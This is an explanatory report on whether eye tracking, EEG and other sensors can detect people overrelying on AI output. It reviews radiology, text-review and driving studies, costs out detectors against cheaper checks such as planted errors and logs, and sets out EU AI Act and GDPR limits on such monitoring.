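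Speeding up isn't a reliable sign of overreliance either. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. Half the scans came with a false AI finding. With AI, inexperienced radiologists read 28% faster and became significantly more suspicious of the healthy vessels it had flagged. Very experienced radiologists read 23% faster but didn't become significantly more suspicious.

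### When the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether wrong AI output changes radiologists' gaze. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme judged 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 images without cancer that it had marked as suspicious.

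On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers made these omission errors despite a median of 14 years' experience. Their fixation rate also fell, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, or about one fixation fewer over a 30-second reading. A difference that small can show up in an average over many readings, but it would be hard to use as a warning about a single mammogram.

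On images that the AI had wrongly marked, fixations were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Yet readers made better decisions, correctly clearing a median of 39% of these images with AI and 21% without it. Readers thus looked slightly less with AI at both sets of images, but their decisions were much worse on one set and better on the other.

Low scores may have reassured the readers. The AI displayed any mark that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a false mark could have a score low enough to suggest that the area was probably harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram with three AI marks, scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. If the scores explain the change, the readers who changed their assessments were following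 the AI's estimates instead of rejecting its marks.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. That would be evidence against a simple familiarity effect, because having seen the images before should affect gaze on all of them. But the AI had correctly left only six images unmarked, so the researchers could easily have missed a small change there. Also, finding a significant change for one group of images and no significant change for another doesn't prove that the two groups differ.

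Taib and colleagues compared readings with and without AI. Detecting overreliance would require looking only at the cancers the AI missed and comparing the gaze of readers who caught them with that of readers who didn't. The fall in fixation rate might be concentrated among readers who missed the cancer, or it might be the same in both groups.

A newer experiment in Gommers's thesis could supply that comparison. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms under three conditions: without AI, with marks available on request, and with all the AI's findings shown at once. The researchers deliberately included 48 images with poor AI results. On those images, the average AUC fell from 0.38 without AI to 0.23 with marks on request and 0.21 with everything shown. Showing the marks only on request therefore didn't protect the radiologists, who still saw the AI's overall category at the start.

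Gommers and colleagues recorded every session with an eye tracker but had not yet analysed the data when they published these results. The data may offer little evidence about missed cancers, because the published percentages imply that only nine of the 48 images showed cancer, or 81 readings per condition. The radiologists caught the cancer in 22 of those readings without AI, 16 with marks on request and 10 with everything shown. They missed most of these cancers even without AI, so misses in the AI conditions often wouldn't result from the AI's advice.

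### Checking AI-written sentences

Much of the AI output people review is text, and the most direct evidence on reviewing text comes from EEG. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a picture for six seconds, followed by a sentence describing it, one word at a time. An AI model had written all 120 sentences, and half of them contained something false about the picture. Participants judged whether each sentence matched the picture and were right 84% of the time.

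When people caught an error, the false word produced a stronger early brain response than a correct word did. The difference began 50 to 120 milliseconds after the word appeared, a stage that Zhu and colleagues associate with attention. False words that people missed did not produce the same strong response. The researchers could also predict from the EEG whether the text contained an error, but less accurately when people had missed it. A workplace detector based on this signal would therefore work worst on the errors that reviewers miss, which are the ones it is meant to catch.

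The published accuracies imply that each person caught about 53 of the 60 errors and missed about seven, so each person's average response to missed errors was also nearly three times as noisy as their average response to caught ones. The same figures imply that each person wrongly rejected about 12 of the 60 correct sentences. Zhu and colleagues left these sentences out of their comparison of brain responses, but including them would have been a useful test. If a correct word that someone wrongly rejects produces the same strong response as a caught error, the EEG shows what the person believes rather than whether the text is true.

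A miss in this task also doesn't necessarily mean overreliance. The picture had disappeared before the sentence began, so people may have accepted a false description because they had forgotten a detail. They also had to judge every sentence, so they could not choose whether to check.

Eye tracking during text review has produced weaker results. The clearest test with planted wrong advice is still Sun and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, in which gaze barely predicted mistakes. *LLM-Supported Decisions* (Reed, 2026) describes a pilot student project that tracked people's gaze by webcam as they judged whether web addresses were safe. People looked more at the guidance when an AI provided it, which might mean they were following it, checking it or simply reading it.

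### Reviews without sensor evidence

No published experiment seems to have recorded eye movements or brain activity while people check a long AI-written document, such as a contract summary or a medical report, for planted errors. Results from experiments that present one sentence at a time may not apply to long documents, because someone reviewing ten pages has to choose which statements to check. Overreliance could start with that choice, which single-sentence experiments remove.

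Sensor evidence on AI agents is just as narrow. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment reviewed single functions that they could run and test within minutes. An agent that sends emails or makes purchases may ask for approval before an irreversible action, and the reviewer may have no way to test it first. The watch data from the experiment are weak evidence of how someone's body would respond with that much at stake.

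In medicine, the evidence comes from still images that radiologists read at a screen. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, notes that no comparable experiment has given ultrasound specialists deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan. They move the probe as they look, so a wrong suggestion could affect which images they collect as well as how they interpret them, and an eye tracker aimed at the screen would miss part of this effect.

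The largest gap may be that none of these experiments recorded people reviewing output that was rarely wrong. Four of the six tasks in the coding experiment began with faulty code, half of Zhu and colleagues' sentences were false, and the AI was wrong on 28 of Taib and colleagues' 60 mammograms. People who meet errors that often have good reason to stay alert. Someone whose assistant has been right for the past 200 outputs may show a different pattern of gaze when reviewing the next one.

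## Using a detector in the workplace

A good assistant is usually right, so workers will rarely accept a wrong answer from it, and most alarms from even a fairly accurate detector will be false. Whether the detector is still worth using depends on how much effort each check takes, how much harm a missed error does, and whether the employer could find the same errors without a sensor.

### How many alarms would be right

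Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 outputs, 5% of them wrong, and reviewers accept 60% of the wrong ones, or 30 errors. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity catches 24 of them. It also raises false alarms for 20% of the other 970 outputs, or 194. About one in nine alarms (24 of 218) is therefore correct.

That share depends heavily on how often the AI errs.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accepted errors | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
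|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 5 | 199 | About 1 in 42 |
| 5% | 30 | 24 | 194 | About 1 in 9 |
| 20% | 120 | 96 | 176 | About 1 in 3 |

The last row may be too favourable, because reviewers who often see errors would probably accept fewer than 60% of them. The first row shows that the same detector becomes much less useful as assistants improve.

One correct alarm in nine is still better than chance, since rechecking 218 outputs at random would find only six or seven accepted errors. But no published detector has shown 80% sensitivity and specificity for accepted errors. The best gaze-only AUC in Sun and colleagues' trials with incorrect advice was 0.61. A detector with that AUC would raise about 650 false alarms to catch the same 24 errors, if its scores follow bell curves of equal width for accepted errors and for everything else. About one alarm in 28 would then be correct, compared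 with one in 33 for outputs picked at random.

Scoring whole shifts instead of single decisions makes the alarms look far more accurate. If the 1,000 outputs come from 20 shifts of 50 and the errors fall at random, about 78% of shifts include at least one accepted error. A detector with 80% sensitivity and specificity would flag 13 or 14 shifts, and 93% of those alarms would be right. But someone would have to search 50 outputs for each alarm, so covering the same 24 errors would mean rechecking about 670 outputs instead of 218. Whole-shift scores are better suited to deciding when people need a break than to catching mistakes.

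### What an alarm could trigger

The simplest response to an alarm is to prompt the worker to check the output again. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of accepted errors, and a missed error takes 120 minutes to repair. The 218 checks take 1,090 minutes, find about 19 errors and save about 2,300 minutes of repairs. With the weaker detector, 676 checks take 3,380 minutes and save the same amount of repair time, so the employer loses time overall.

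By the same figures, rechecking only the flagged outputs is the best policy if a missed error wastes about 1 to 14 hours. Below that range, even flagged outputs aren't worth a five-minute check. Above it, rechecking everything is better, because the 782 outputs without an alarm still include six accepted errors. For the weaker detector, the range is only about 3 to 6 hours. High stakes alone are therefore not a good reason to use a detector, since they may justify checking every output.

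An alarm could also send the output to a second reviewer, who may notice what the first one overlooked. If handing over each case takes another five minutes, the 218 alarms take 2,180 minutes, almost as much time as they save. The second reviewer should not see that a colleague has already approved the output, or they may defer to the colleague as well as the AI.

Delaying approval takes much less time. A ten-second pause for each of the 218 alarms adds up to 36 minutes, but it gives the reviewer no new information. Srinivasan and Thomason tested such pauses on people answering science questions, using trust ratings instead of a sensor. Anyone whose trust rating was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds before making a final decision, which reduced overreliance.

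The researchers also tried counter-explanations, which give reasons why the AI's answer may be wrong. In an experiment with a real language model, people with trust above 8 switched to 42% of the AI's wrong answers that they had at first disagreed with, compared with 56% without the adaptive explanations. In earlier experiments with a simulated AI, showing counter-explanations every time was generally less helpful than showing them only when trust was high, which supports timing an intervention.

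A stronger response would be to take the AI's help away. *Adaptive automation*, a paper on distracted driving, notes that drivers may ignore alerts and describes a system that hands control back to them when they stop watching the road. A reviewing tool could similarly hide the AI's next answer until the reviewer has given their own.

### Experiments that adapted help to sensor data

No published experiment seems to have changed an AI assistant's help in response to a sensor and then counted how often people accepted the assistant's wrong output. The nearest evidence comes from driving. In the test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but did not stop some of them from crashing. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) analysed data from 54 of those drivers and found three patterns of behaviour before the hazard that were associated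 with crashing.

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested a live eye tracker with 25 military students who commanded a simulated convoy and three drones. If a student did not look at the relevant part of the screen within three seconds of a critical change, the system showed a warning message, a colour change or a blinking box. Students performed better with these cues, and 88% did not notice the cues.

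That result doesn't establish that the eye tracker helped, because the comparison condition had no such cues. Showing the same cues after every critical change might have worked as well. The researchers also measured mission success, not reliance on wrong AI output. Longer and more frequent fixations on critical areas were associated with worse performance, so software that treated long looks as careful monitoring could have misjudged these students.

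*From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes an AI assistant that used people's gaze to infer what help they needed. Users had to steer it less and remembered more of the material, but someone can remember an answer well without having checked it.

In training, the drone-highlighting system in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* receives a penalty of 500 for each highlight and 100 for each time step in which the simulated operator doesn't know that a rotor has failed. A highlight is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more than about five such steps. In one example, the system highlighted a rotor that had recovered, then removed the highlight once the simulated operator had looked at it.

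These results are preliminary. The researchers judged examples of the system's behaviour instead of measuring an improvement, and the system failed to highlight some critical situations. A model predicted the operator's gaze, so its mistakes affect what the system learns. The researchers plan to test the system with real users but have not yet done so.

An alarm that works well could also create a new form of overreliance if people treat its silence as proof that they have checked properly. De Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology designed a driving system with this problem in mind. An eye tracker triggered automated backup when drivers were distracted, but the car didn't announce whether the backup was on, so that drivers would have less reason to depend on it. They tested several versions of the automation and backup on 91 people in a simulator. An employer could similarly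 send doubtful approvals to a second reviewer without telling the first, though secrecy about monitoring raises legal and ethical problems.

### Cheaper ways to catch the same errors

An employer can test reviewers by planting errors in the AI assistant's output. If reviewers accept 12 of 20 planted errors, the employer can directly estimate their overreliance rate at 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The test doesn't reveal which real errors they accepted, but it may make them more careful. That effect may fade, so the employer would have to repeat the test. The employer would also have to remove every planted error before anyone used the output.

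Software can use time and interaction logs to flag individual decisions. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, people with low overreliance tended to read the task carefully first, while those with high overreliance kept returning to the chatbot's answers. Some hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the misinformation, so software that counted every follow-up question as a check would misclassify them. The researchers present these patterns as a first step towards live detection but did not test an alarm.

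Logs work best when software can record the necessary check. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. A law firm could require someone to open each cited case before filing, and software could record whether they did.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer can also reduce overreliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But Liu and colleagues warn that such methods add mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice. These methods also don't eliminate overreliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on a task where people answered before they saw a recommendation. The researchers counted a switch to wrong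 AI advice as automation bias, and found rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The method is still useful because it records every switched answer, and an employer can send these to a second reviewer.

The table compares these options on the invented case of 1,000 outputs and 30 accepted errors. It assumes that:

- the 200 fastest approvals include half of the accepted errors
- 20 planted errors, at 15 minutes each to prepare and review, reduce acceptance of wrong outputs from 60% to 40%
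- answering first takes 10 minutes per output and reduces acceptance to 30%

| Method | Staff time (minutes) | Errors found or prevented | Minutes per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor with 80% sensitivity and specificity | 1,090 | 19 | 57 |
| Recheck the 200 fastest approvals | 1,000 | 12 | 83 |
| Plant 20 errors | 300 | 10 | 30 |
| Answer first on every output | 10,000 | 15 | 667 |

An employer would have to measure these effects, since different assumptions could change the ranking. The figure for the sensor also leaves out equipment, calibration and lost recordings. Having reviewers answer first costs so much here because they do all the work themselves, but an employer could require it only for a small sample or for the riskiest outputs.

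A timer costs almost nothing, so a sensor has to be judged by how much it improves on one. In this example, the sensor's alarms cover nine more accepted errors than the timer's and require only 18 more checks. That improvement would easily justify the extra checks, but nobody has shown one of that size on real accepted errors.

### Where a sensor could add something

A physiological sensor is most likely to be useful in jobs where people watch a machine and seldom act. Someone supervising drones may press nothing for 40 minutes because everything is normal or because they have stopped watching, and the activity log is empty either way. Asking them for their own answer before showing the AI's makes no sense when there is no separate question to answer, and planting a fault in a moving vehicle to see whether they notice could be dangerous.

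*Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car, driving without human input, killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area while the backup driver was watching TV on a phone. An eye tracker could have detected that the driver was looking away, without estimating the driver's trust in the car. The same is true of office work only where the evidence is already on the screen and a person can check it without clicking or scrolling.

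### Failures in daily use

Jei and colleagues calibrated the eye tracker at the start of every trial but still had to discard eye-tracking data from the trials with cues for two of the 25 students. If a workplace tracker failed for 8% of outputs, 80 of the 1,000 would have no score. Treating them as safe would lose about two of the 24 catches, while rechecking all of them would raise the number of checks from 218 to about 280. The tracker in Jei and colleagues' experiment also covered only the main map, although the students had four displays. Software that tracked only one display could misclassify a look at another as inattention.

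People differ so much that a detector may need examples of accepted errors from each reviewer. In the invented case, someone who reviews 50 outputs a day accepts an average of 1.5 errors a day. Collecting 20 examples would take about 13 working days, and somebody would have to audit every output to identify them. Planting about 33 errors would yield the same number of examples, but the employer would then already have a direct measure of that person's overreliance. Recording a baseline during ordinary work is also a problem if the reviewer is already complacent, because the software will treat complacency as normal.

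A fixed threshold can quickly become unreliable as reviewers' physiological readings drift. If reviewers relax during the day and the detector's specificity falls from 80% to 60%, the number of false alarms per 1,000 outputs doubles to 388. Only about one alarm in 17 would be correct, even if the detector still caught 24 errors. Separate thresholds for morning and afternoon might help, but people tire at different rates.

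Workers can also learn to fool the sensor. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that some drivers have placed objects on the steering wheel to fool systems that check for hands. A reviewer could rest their eyes on a source document for the required time without reading it, particularly if alarms affected their pay. A test with planted errors is harder to fool, because the reviewer has to find the error to pass.

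### What EU law allows

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can remain aware of automation bias, as appropriate and proportionate, but it doesn't require anyone to measure that bias with a sensor. The Act also restricts using sensors to detect overreliance, because Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

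The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but as of December 2026 Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as certain medical devices. It also softened a separate duty, so employers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it.

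The main official interpretation of the ban is *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which doesn't bind the courts. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, but defines such data broadly enough to include eye tracking, heartbeats, EEG and typing patterns. The table applies this interpretation to the states a detector might infer.

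| What the software infers | Probable position at work | What the Commission says |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Outside the ban | Fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion |
| Where someone is looking | Outside the ban if the software infers no emotion | Schools may track gaze during online exams to detect cheating |
| Attention | Uncertain, with a serious risk of a ban | Schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention |
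| Boredom or anxiety | Banned unless it creates a specific danger | Work with dangerous machines or chemicals may qualify |
| Trust | Uncertain, with a serious risk of a ban | It doesn't mention trust, but says that calling an emotion an attitude doesn't avoid the ban |

Trust is the hardest case because an employer could argue that it is a judgement about the assistant's reliability and not an emotion. That argument is weak if the detector infers trust from signs that the person is calm, because it must first infer an emotional state. A tool that only records whether a reviewer looked at the contract is easier to defend.

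The Commission interprets the safety exception narrowly. The exception covers threats to life and health but not to property, and use must be strictly necessary and proportionate. A hospital might be able to use the exception for radiologists, but a company checking invoices could not. The employer must also consider whether less intrusive methods would serve the same purpose, so evidence that planted errors or ordinary logs work as well would count against using a sensor. The Commission allows emotion recognition for personal training if the results are not shared with human resources staff and do not affect the employment relationship.

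A detector outside the ban may still count as high-risk, because the Act puts permitted emotion recognition in that category, along with AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Employers must also follow national rules on consulting workers or their representatives, and member states may give workers stronger protection. Since December 2026, the EU's Platform Work Directive has also banned digital labour platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This ban could apply to people who review AI output through such platforms.

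The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies, and it defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A gaze record used only to check whether someone opened a document may therefore fall outside the GDPR's special rules on biometrics, although it is still personal data. Heart or EEG recordings can reveal illness, and the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies. An employee's consent is a weak basis for such processing because someone who fears for their job may not feel free to refuse.

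### Employers' reasons and workers' objections

Employers have a legitimate safety argument for using a detector when a missed error could kill someone. Investigators have named drivers' overreliance on automation as a contributing factor in several crashes, and an employer that can foresee overreliance has reason to prevent it. A warning may also protect the worker, who could otherwise be blamed for an accident that the system's design made likely.

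Workers can reply that a sensor worn all day records far more than their attention to one task. It may reveal a heart condition, and the Commission notes that continuous monitoring with wearables can itself increase stress. Workers also have good reason to object to any use of alarm counts in performance reviews. With the detector in the invented case, someone who reviews 50 outputs a day would trigger about 10 alarms if they never accepted an error and about 11 if they accepted 60% of errors.
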